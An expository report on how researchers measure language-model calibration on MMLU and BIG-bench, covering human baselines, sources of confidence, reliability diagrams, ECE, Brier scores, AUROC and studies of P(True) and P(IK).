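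Estimating the percentage of people a system outperforms requires a large sample. If the system outperforms half the people in a sample, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 people and about 3 with 1,000. Claims about the top 1% require even more people, because a sample of 100 contains only about one person at that level.

The right human sample depends on the claim. Adults with a high-school education are a sensible reference group for general reasoning, but many of them would do little better than chance on MMLU's professional subjects. To support a claim that a model outperforms doctors, researchers need to test doctors on medicine and motivate them to do well. Declerck and colleagues recommend proper training and higher pay for human participants because developers also put great effort into improving their systems.

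A better human sample would fix only the human side of the comparison. Burnell and colleagues also ask for secret test questions, independent checks of results, and estimates of how much a system's score varies when it repeats a task. Without secret questions, even a perfect human baseline would leave some doubt about how much the models had memorised.

Readers also need enough information to judge the baseline for themselves. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. They developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and other organisations, and they note that much of it applies to other subjects. When a developer compares a model with people, the standard asks for:

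- who the people were and how the researchers recruited them;
- how well they did, with statistics, and how their test differed from the model's;
- how the researchers got them to perform, such as the instructions, time and incentives they had.

If there is no human baseline, the developer should explain why and offer another comparison. Under the standard, the developer should also report how many times the model took the test and how uncertain its score is. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard assesses the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could meet it fully by describing a poor baseline honestly. Even that would improve on MMLU's 34.5% human baseline, which was reported with almost no information about the people who took the test.

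Declerck and colleagues would go further and publish every person's individual answers. Other researchers could then recalculate the human score as an average, a median or a majority vote, and leave out questions whose answer keys turned out to be wrong. If MMLU's original human data were available in this form, researchers could check whether the crowd workers did better on easy subjects than on hard ones, as they should have if they were trying.

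Reporting practice still varies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the STREAM reporting standard and found that they differed noticeably from it.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the field usually treats a problem as solved once an AI system working alone beats a human baseline. They argue that this encourages developers to build replacements for people, and that researchers should also measure how well people and AI systems work together. They accept that tests of AI systems alone are useful as a quick and cheap first check, but cite a study in which maximising a system's own accuracy could make the combined team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the system would be wrong.

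## How is a model's confidence obtained and compared with its accuracy?

To study calibration, researchers need to know whether each answer was right and how confident the model was in it. They check the answers against an answer key. To measure confidence, they read the probability the model gave to the letter it chose, ask the model to state a number, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. These methods can give very different confidences for the same answer, so a report that a model is overconfident means little unless the reader knows which method the researchers used.

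### The probability of the chosen letter

On MMLU, researchers can use the highest of the four rescaled letter probabilities as the model's confidence. This takes a single run of the model but requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial providers do not reveal.

Researchers must also choose whether to count only the chosen letter or all four. In the earlier basketball example, counting only the chosen letter gives one data point, a right answer with 50% confidence. Counting all four adds three more, for wrong options with 35%, 10% and 5% confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used all the options for their charts but only the top one for their main summary number, and noted that using only the top one made the calibration error larger. With all four options, average confidence is always 25% and exactly a quarter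 of the options are correct, so comparing the averages cannot reveal overconfidence. Calibration figures from two studies are comparable only if the researchers made the same choice in both.

The probability a model gives an answer also depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, had five open models answer questions from four datasets, including four MMLU subjects, in a few words instead of by letter. They then measured the probability of the same answers after different text. The average was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. With the bare question, the models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. With the original prompt, they looked overconfident in all 20. The ranking of the answers by probability also changed, and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76.

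Confidence measured from answer letters is probably less sensitive to wording than confidence measured from free answers. When the options are visible, the model doesn't have to divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which Kadavath and colleagues give as a reason for listing them. But some models are biased toward a particular letter, and this still affects the confidence.

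Letter probabilities are hardest to interpret when a model reasons in writing before answering. If the reasoning ends with "so it must be B", the letter B is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher answer probability could indicate a correct answer with reasoning off but an error with reasoning on.

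### A number that the model states

Researchers can instead ask the model to state a confidence from 0 to 100 with its answer. This method needs only the model's text output, so it works with every commercial model, and users could get the same information. However, the model generates this number the same way it generates any other text, and the number need not match the model's token probabilities.

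Stated confidence is usually a round number. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models questions from MMLU and two other tests. Each model's three most common confidence values made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were right.

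The choice of scale also matters. Every model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual scale. When Dai and Wang used a scale from 60 to 100, stated confidence still clustered near the top instead of spreading over the new range. The models seem partly to repeat familiar numbers instead of placing their confidence on the given scale.

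A model's stated confidences can also contradict each other. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open models about each of the four options of an MMLU question separately. For the assistant version of Qwen3 30B, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 68 points. Only one option in four is correct, so a gap that large means the four confidences added up to at least 170% on average. The six models were also, on average, about 18 points more confident in the same answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it came from the user.

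*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on the same questions and found that the stated numbers were 25 to 60 points higher on average. Asking for words instead of numbers may reduce overconfidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to give a number, but in only 14% when it could use words. That result comes from one model, and computing a calibration error still requires converting words such as "fairly sure" into numbers.

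Some replies contain no usable number. Leaving them out can make a model that refuses mainly on hard questions look better than it is. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tests stated confidence on four-option questions, therefore replaces each such reply with a random answer at 25% confidence.

### Agreement among repeated samples

The third method is to sample several answers to the same question, as Google did with Gemini Ultra, and use the share that give the most common answer as the confidence. If 8 of 10 samples end in B, the confidence is 80%. This method also needs only the model's text, but it multiplies the computation by the number of samples. Using few samples makes the confidence coarse, since ten samples can only produce multiples of 10%.

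When a model answers directly with a letter, measuring agreement across repeated samples only estimates the letter probabilities, and it takes more computation than reading them directly. If B has a probability of 80%, about 80% of the samples will be B. Agreement adds information when the model reasons first, because each sample can follow a different line of reasoning. It then measures how often those lines reach the same answer, which the letter probability at the end of a single line cannot measure.

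The weakness of the method is that a model can make the same mistake every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples that students had collected, 50 for each question and setting. In every setting, the majority answer was more likely to be correct when more samples agreed, but the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, but its accuracy was about the same.

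Some of this agreement comes from the position of the options. A model that tends to pick B when it is unsure will give the same answer repeatedly for a reason unrelated to the question. According to Althoubi, the accuracy of the majority answer in Ding's study fell from 50% to 29% when the options were shuffled.

When a model reasons before answering, its wrong answers to the same question are more likely to match. Althoubi drew eight samples per question and computed the chance that two wrong answers to the same question were identical. For Qwen3 32B on MMLU-Pro, that chance was 59% with reasoning off and 77% with reasoning on. It rose in all ten comparisons across five tests and two model sizes. Reasoning also made the model wrong less often, but comparing its samples was less likely to reveal the mistakes it still made.

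No source of confidence is clearly the best. Ding compared stated confidence with agreement on 50 GPQA questions and found a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Kim and Kang found that in 8 of their 20 combinations, changing only the text before the answer changed whether stated confidence or token probabilities performed better.

### Reliability diagrams

Once every answer has a confidence, researchers compare the confidences with the results. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

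P(answer is right | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1.

When confidence comes from letter probabilities, hardly any two answers have exactly the same confidence, so researchers can't measure accuracy at each exact confidence level. Instead, they sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, called bins, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at three levels of confidence, so that each level can be its own bin.

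| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 44 | 0.88 | +0.07 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | −0.05 |

A reliability diagram plots these bins with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one. A perfectly calibrated model's points all lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Here the model is overconfident at 0.95 and 0.70, where its points lie below the diagonal, and slightly underconfident at 0.40, where its point lies just above it.

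Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin. A point far from the diagonal might represent half the answers on the test or only three. Many papers therefore print a histogram of the confidences next to the diagram.

### Five summary numbers

To compare many models, researchers reduce the diagram to a single number. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of answers, and bin *k* contains *n*ₖ answers with average confidence *c*ₖ and accuracy *a*ₖ. Σ means a sum over all bins, or over all answers for the Brier score.

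Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × |*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ|

For the example, this is 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.075, so the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 7.5 percentage points on average.

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging, then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more:

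RMS error = √[ Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × (*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² ]

The example gives √0.00595, or 0.077, which is only slightly higher than the ECE because the three gaps are similar in size. If one bin were off by 0.50 and the others were perfect, the two measures would differ much more.

Mean overconfidence is average confidence minus overall accuracy. The model's average confidence is 0.765 and its accuracy is 0.71, so its overconfidence is 0.055. Unlike the two measures above, this one can be negative, which means the model is underconfident.

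The Brier score needs no bins. It compares the confidence *p*ᵢ in each answer with the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1 / *n*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A right answer at 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. The six wrong answers at 0.95 therefore contribute 5.4 of the total of 18.0. Dividing the total by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.180, where a lower score is better.

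AUROC measures discrimination. The model has 71 right answers and 29 wrong ones, which makes 71 × 29 = 2,059 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,210 pairs, and the two are tied in 579. Counting ties as half,

AUROC = (1,210 + 579 / 2) / 2,059 ≈ 0.73.

Changing the confidences without changing their order does not affect AUROC. If the model had stated 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 instead of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40, its AUROC would still be 0.73, but its ECE would rise to 0.27.

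### A perfectly calibrated model that is no help

A second model might also get 71 of 100 answers right but state a confidence of 0.71 every time. All its answers then fall into one bin, whose confidence equals its accuracy, so its ECE, RMS error and mean overconfidence are all zero, which is better than the first model's results. But like the forecaster who says "30%" every morning, it does not help anyone decide what to do. Its AUROC is 0.5, and its Brier score is 0.71 × 0.29 = 0.206, which is worse than the first model's 0.180.

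The Brier score can detect this problem because it depends on both calibration and discrimination. With *a* as the overall accuracy, it splits into three parts:

Brier score = *a*(1 − *a*) + Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*)(*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*)(*a*ₖ − *a*)²

The first part depends only on accuracy and is the score a model would get if it always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence. The second part is a penalty for poor calibration, equal to the square of the RMS error. The third is a credit for discrimination, which grows as the accuracies of the bins move further from the overall accuracy.

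| | First model | Always 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| Set by accuracy alone | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| Penalty for poor calibration | +0.006 | 0 |
| Credit for discrimination | −0.032 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.180 | 0.206 |

Poor calibration adds 0.006 to the first model's Brier score, while the fact that its more confident answers are more often right lowers it by 0.032. Correcting its three confidences to 0.88, 0.60 and 0.45 would remove the calibration penalty and reduce the score to 0.174. Its AUROC would remain 0.73 because the order of the answers would not change. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidences with a single number, is one way to attempt such a correction.

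*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) uses a two-part version that combines the first and third parts into one term, which it calls sharpness. Both versions are exact if all answers in a bin have the same confidence, as they do here, and approximate otherwise.

Because accuracy sets the first part, Brier scores are easy to misread when models differ in accuracy. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions and always states 25% gets 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. That is better than the 0.206 of the model that always states 0.71, even though the guesser is much less accurate. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use 0.1875 as the baseline for their test, and 5 of the 15 models they tried did worse. The two best models tied at 0.103, but they may not have been equally well calibrated, since one could have had better calibration and the other better discrimination or accuracy.

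### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it really believes. The Brier score has this property. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has a probability *q* of being right but reports *p*. The expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the reported confidence. The term before it is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse.

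Penalizing the plain distance between confidence and outcome, without squaring it, would reward forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. Here are the expected penalties for a forecaster who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right.

| Reported confidence | Squared distance (Brier) | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

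Under the Brier score, the honest 0.70 is best. With the plain distance, the forecaster does best by claiming certainty.

ECE isn't a proper scoring rule either. If the first model's three groups of answers really have chances of 88%, 60% and 45% of being correct, it can get an ECE of zero by reporting those chances. But it can also get zero by reporting 71% for every answer, which hides the differences between the groups. The Brier score would be lower, and so better, for the separate chances (0.174) than for the uniform 71% (0.206). This flaw in ECE matters most when developers use it to train or select models, because a model optimised for ECE alone could learn to give uninformative confidences.

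### How bins and sample size change ECE

The ECE of a set of answers depends on how researchers draw the bins. Guo and colleagues divide the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. With two bins of equal width, the 100 answers in the example still have an ECE of 0.075. With two bins of 50 answers each, the answers at 0.70 and 0.40 fall in the same bin, where the average confidence is 0.58 and the accuracy is 0.54. Overconfidence at one level partly cancels underconfidence at the other, so ECE falls to 0.055.

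In the worst case, errors within a bin cancel out completely. Suppose a bin runs from 0.5 to 1 and contains 50 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 45 are right, and 50 with confidence 0.9, of which 30 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the bin shows no error, although the model's confidence is 0.3 too low for the first group and 0.3 too high for the second.

Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can only make the measured error smaller than the true one. For a model that classifies photographs, they measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with the usual 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports the same problem with 15 bins and notes that the size of the test limits the number of bins.

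Too few answers in each bin cause the opposite error. If a model's confidence and true accuracy in a bin are both 80%, the accuracy measured from ten answers will typically differ from 80% by about 10 points by chance. ECE counts differences in either direction as error, so these random gaps raise it instead of cancelling out. With 1,400 answers in the bin, the typical difference is less than 1 point.

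Splitting MMLU's answers into ten bins of equal size puts about 1,400 in each bin for the whole test, but only ten in each for a subject with 100 questions. A perfectly calibrated model could therefore have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.10 by chance on one small subject, but not on the whole test.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this effect in a million simulations of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 200 answers and 15 bins of equal width. The measured ECE was consistently well above zero. In further tests, bins with equal numbers of answers gave more accurate estimates than bins of equal width. The error can also lead to a poor choice of method for correcting a model's confidence. When the researchers used ordinary ECE to choose between three such methods, they chose the best one for only 3 of 10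 models. With their own version of ECE, which adjusts the number of bins to the data, they chose the best one for 7.

Stated confidence is also hard to bin because it clusters on so few values. If a model states 100 for two thirds of its answers, forming ten equal groups means arbitrarily separating answers with the same confidence. Bins of equal width avoid this, but most of them will be nearly empty. A common value such as 90 also falls on the boundary between two bins, so the result can depend on which bin the software puts it in. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use ten ordinary bins and an eleventh for answers with a stated confidence of exactly 1. When a model uses only a few values, the cleanest solution is to give each value its own bin, as in the worked example.

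### Errors that cancel across a subject

Hendrycks and colleagues first checked GPT-3's calibration on MMLU by comparing its average confidence with its accuracy in each subject. This treats each subject as a single bin. A large difference proves that the model is badly calibrated in that subject, but a small difference does not prove that it is well calibrated.

Suppose a subject has 200 questions. On 100 of them the model's confidence is 0.90 and it gets 75 right. On the other 100 its confidence is 0.50 and it gets 65 right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so mean overconfidence is zero. But confidence is 0.15 too high on the first half and 0.15 too low on the second, so ECE is 0.15. With the same bins, mean overconfidence is never larger than ECE, and ECE is never larger than RMS error. Hendrycks and colleagues also reported RMS error, which was 19.4% for Elementary Mathematics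 without examples in the prompt.

Overconfidence on hard tests also offsets underconfidence on easy ones when results are averaged. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models for their confidence on several sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%. This 9-point gap doesn't describe either kind of test well, because the models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test and nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

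ECE over a whole test can also hide differences between subjects, because each bin combines answers from all of them. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, give an example with four answers, all at a confidence of 0.8. Two answers on one topic have chances of 0.6 and 0.7 of being right, and the other two have chances of 0.9 and 1.0. The average is 0.8, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its answers on the first topic are right 65% of the time, not 80%. On MMLU, a model could be overconfident about law and underconfident about biology and still have an ECE near zero.

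Combining subjects can also produce a higher AUROC than the model has in any single subject. Suppose a model states 0.9 for all 100 questions in an easy subject and gets 90 right, then states 0.5 for all 100 in a hard subject and gets 50 right. Its AUROC within each subject is 0.5, because every answer has the same confidence, but its AUROC over both subjects together is 0.74. The confidence scores distinguish the easy subject from the hard one but not right answers from wrong ones within either, so they would not help someone studying one subject decide which answers to check.

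## Were early models calibrated on MMLU and BIG-bench?

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that language models "frequently do not know when they are wrong". Anthropic researchers also used MMLU in their 2022 study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The newer models were better calibrated, but the two groups measured calibration differently, which may explain part of the contrast.

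### GPT-3 on MMLU

Hendrycks and colleagues compared GPT-3's average confidence with its accuracy on each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Without examples in the prompt, confidence and accuracy differed by up to 24 percentage points, and their correlation across subjects was 0.63. With solved examples in the prompt, the largest gap was 14 points and the correlation was 0.81.

The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. GPT-3's confidence therefore accounted for about 40% of the variation in its accuracy across subjects when it was given no examples, and about 66% when it was given some. But a correlation only measures whether the model is more confident in its better subjects. If its confidence were exactly 20 points too high in every subject, the correlation would still be 1.

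The 24-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but the 14-point gap is less clear. Accuracy on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points. If a perfectly calibrated model with GPT-3's accuracy took 57 tests of that length, the largest gap would typically be about 12 points by chance. Many MMLU subjects have more than 100 questions, so the largest chance gap on the real test would be somewhat smaller. GPT-3 may still have been miscalibrated when it had examples, but the gap in its worst subject is only weak evidence of that.

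Subject averages also can't show whether GPT-3 was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Hendrycks and colleagues looked at some of its confident mistakes individually. One question was how many chromosomes all human somatic cells (ordinary body cells) contain. The answer is 46, but GPT-3 chose 23, the number of chromosome pairs, with 97.5% confidence. Many of its other confident mistakes were also correct answers to slightly different questions. One such mistake doesn't prove miscalibration, since a calibrated model gets one in 40 of the answers it gives with 97.5% confidence wrong.

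### Gopher and the first BIG-bench results

*Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind's Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters, scored 60.0% on MMLU, compared with GPT-3's 43.9%, and that its predictions were well calibrated.

The evidence for Gopher's calibration is a single chart with one point per subject and no error figure. Like the test of GPT-3, it could miss errors that cancel out within a subject. Gopher's accuracy also varied more across subjects (24% to 84%) than GPT-3's (26% to 69%), and errors of a given size look smaller when the points are more spread out. DeepMind had removed text resembling some older tests from Gopher's training data, but not text resembling MMLU. If Gopher had memorised some answers, it would have been confident and right on those questions, which would make it look better calibrated.

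The BIG-bench team measured calibration for many models, ranging from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. Kadavath and colleagues, who wrote the Anthropic study, summarise the result by saying that calibration improved with model size. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of BIG-bench's 450 authors, adds that calibration remained poor in absolute terms.

### Anthropic's study of base models

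Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models, with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. They used all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, all of MMLU and three other tests: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), LogiQA (logic) and QuALITY (questions about long passages).

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" used the prompt format from the Gopher study. A typical prompt asks who was the first president of the United States, lists three names labelled (A), (B) and (C), and ends with "Answer:". The researchers then measured the probability the model assigned to each letter. With this format, the largest models were well calibrated on BIG-bench, MMLU and even TruthfulQA.

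Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It was typically good without solved examples and better with five. The BIG-bench examples came from the same task as the question, while the MMLU examples could come from any subject, so a law question might follow five solved biology questions.

More examples in the prompt do not always improve calibration. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) tested GPT-3 on questions without answer options. With 64 examples, its accuracy was 5.8 points higher than with two, but its calibration was worse.

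Calibration was also poorer in BIG-bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write out the whole answer. This is probably because the wording of an option then affects its probability.

However, lettered options only work for models that can use them. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Stanford's HELM project, gives an extreme example. OPT, an open model with 175 billion parameters, scored 79.1% on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag when each ending was in a separate prompt. It scored 30.2%, close to chance, when all the endings were in the same prompt, as in a multiple-choice exam. Letter probabilities from such a model would reveal little about its knowledge.

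### Accuracy and calibration across tasks

Larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. To test whether calibration was a by-product of accuracy, Kadavath and colleagues plotted calibration error against accuracy for every BIG-bench task, after rescaling accuracy so that chance was zero. They found no noticeable correlation.

A model that answers 80% of questions correctly with 99% confidence is badly calibrated, while one that guesses at random among four options with 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

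*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that open models of all sizes scored only slightly above chance on a language-understanding test, but the larger ones had lower calibration error because they were less confident. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studied small models that state their confidence in words or numbers, and reports that median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% at every size. The larger models were better calibrated only because their higher accuracy was closer to their stated confidence.

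The relationship between accuracy and calibration also depends on the test. Among the 30 models in the HELM study, higher accuracy went with worse calibration on HellaSwag but with better calibration on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. More recently, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found in *ConfidenceBench* that the most accurate of the 15 models they tested was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

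Increasing model size improves calibration less when models write longer text. *LitCab* (2023) found that larger models in the same family were generally better calibrated on short answers, but not necessarily on sentences and paragraphs. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared base models' uncertainty when generating text with how well they predict real text. The mismatch shrank so slowly with scale that reducing it to a tenth would require about ten billion times as much training data.

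Later work supports the finding that base models are well calibrated, at least for short answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, and measured their confidence in the meaning of an answer instead of its exact wording. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned in writing first.

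### Good averages and poor subjects

Kadavath and colleagues drew one reliability diagram for all of MMLU and one for all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench. Combining subjects in one diagram can hide miscalibration, because overconfidence in one subject can offset underconfidence in another. The study's appendix includes several tasks that have many questions and fairly bad calibration.

Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, found that LLaMA-65B was well calibrated on MMLU as a whole, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was higher in most individual subjects than on the combined test. In an example with five subjects, the combined ECE was 0.02, while the ECE in Virology, the worst of the five, was about 0.07.

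Part of this difference comes from sample size, since random variation raises ECE more on a single subject than on the whole test. Li, Khandelwal and Guu acknowledge that subjects with few questions make their diagrams jagged, but they found the same pattern in a larger dataset on whether one sentence follows from another. Virology is also a poor example, because the later audit of MMLU found errors in 57 of the 100 virology questions it checked. Errors in the answer key may therefore explain some of the apparent miscalibration.

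A difference in method helps to reconcile the results from 2020 and 2022. Hendrycks and colleagues compared average confidence with average accuracy in each subject, which exposes any subject where the model is too confident overall. The 2022 study combined the subjects, which can hide overconfidence in one of them. This difference probably doesn't explain everything, because Gopher also looked well calibrated when DeepMind plotted its results by subject.

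### "None of the above"

A model can choose well from a list just by deciding which option is better than the others. Kadavath and colleagues wanted to know whether it could also tell when every option was wrong, so they replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above". This became the right answer only when the option it replaced had been correct.

Suppose a model gives 5%, 25%, 10% and 60% to options A to D, and D is correct. The researchers then replace D with "none of the above". A model that only compares the concrete options might ignore the new one and divide all of the probability among A, B and C in the same proportions as before. B would get 25/40, or 62.5%. The model would be slightly more confident in B, which is wrong, than it was in D.

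The real models had a similar problem. On MMLU, the change greatly reduced accuracy and made the probabilities for option D much less accurate. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and giving it five or 20 solved examples did not fix this. A few of the altered questions had no clear answer, but Kadavath and colleagues judged that the change made sense for the vast majority of MMLU questions.

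*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 28 newer models, which reasoned in writing before answering. When "none of the above" was correct, scores fell by roughly 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3, for example, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. Scores changed little when "none of the above" replaced a wrong option. The drop was much smaller in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer first and then choose "none of the above" if that answer isn't listed.

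Confidence fell much less than accuracy, so the models were more overconfident when "none of the above" was correct. GPT-4o mini's confidence in its chosen letter, for example, was only about 3 points lower on average on these questions.

Students showed the same weakness in a study that Tam and colleagues cite. Their average scores fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer, a relative drop of about a third, which is slightly larger than DeepSeek-V3's. Some of the models' drop may also come from unsuitable questions. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to select questions for which the option made sense, but its choices agreed with human judgments in only 72% of a sample of 200.

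Part of the problem is that models choose "none of the above" too rarely. After Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on similar questions, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. The model had apparently learned to choose that option more often, but had only partly learned when to choose it.

### P(True): judging a proposed answer

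Kadavath and colleagues also removed the competing options, showing the model a question with one proposed answer and asking whether that answer was true or false. The probability the model gives to "True" is called P(True). For BIG-bench, they used the correct answer to each question and one randomly chosen wrong answer. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on these judgments, except for overconfidence when its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%.

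The models then judged their own answers to questions that covered trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, missing words in stories, and short computer programs. This is harder than judging the options in a multiple-choice exam, because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible. Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models.

P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained only six solved examples, which the researchers had written and reused for every kind of question. In arithmetic, the largest model gave nearly all of its answers a probability above 50%, whether they were right or wrong. With 20 examples from the same test as the question, P(True) was well calibrated. Adding examples mostly improved calibration rather than discrimination, which suggests that the model could already tell many right answers from wrong ones but assigned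 them inaccurate probabilities.

P(True) also helped select good answers. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall. Judgments of short answers improved further when the prompt included five of the model's own attempts at the question. This helped less with programs and word problems, which need longer answers.

### P(IK): predicting success before answering

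P(IK), short for "the probability that I know", is the model's estimate, before proposing any answer, of its chance of answering a question correctly. Unlike P(True), it required extra training. The researchers had the model answer each question in a trivia dataset 30 times. If 20 answers were right, for example, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" into the training data. They added an output to the model and trained the whole model to predict these labels.

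P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions. Other kinds of questions were a harder test, and the table gives the results for the largest model. AUROC measures how well P(IK) separates questions the model usually gets right from the rest. The broader training covered every kind of question in the table except the word problems.

| Questions | Trivia training: AUROC | Trivia training: Brier | Broader training: AUROC | Broader training: Brier |
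|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words in stories | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

When trained only on trivia, the model had an AUROC above 0.5 on every other kind of question, so it had learned something that applied beyond trivia. But its probabilities were often wrong. In arithmetic, it separated easy questions from hard ones very well, yet its Brier score of 0.194 was not much better than the 0.25 it would have got by always giving a probability of 50%. On the missing-word questions, its Brier score was much worse than 0.25, because it gave low probabilities to nearly all of them, including many it could answer.

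The broader training improved every result, but only the word problems were still an unfamiliar kind of question for the model. AUROC on these problems rose from 0.624 to 0.752. Their Brier scores look better than they should, because the model got most of the problems wrong and could score well just by giving low probabilities.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the researchers had trained it only on questions without such help. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised the estimate to 78%. On word problems, misleading hints also raised P(IK), but less than correct hints did. Hints from unrelated problems lowered it.

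### Do models know what they know?

The model's good calibration on multiple-choice questions may only reflect an ability to compare the options it sees. Rescaling the letter probabilities to add up to 100% assumes that one of the options is right, so good calibration shows that the model weighs the options sensibly, but not that it would notice if all of them were wrong. Its failure with "none of the above" fits this explanation.

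But comparing options can't explain P(True), which concerns a single answer, or P(IK), which the model gives before any answer exists. Both help predict whether the model will be right. To produce reliable probabilities, however, P(True) required solved examples from the same test, and P(IK) required training on similar questions. The study also focused mainly on base models, and the versions trained with human feedback initially looked badly calibrated.

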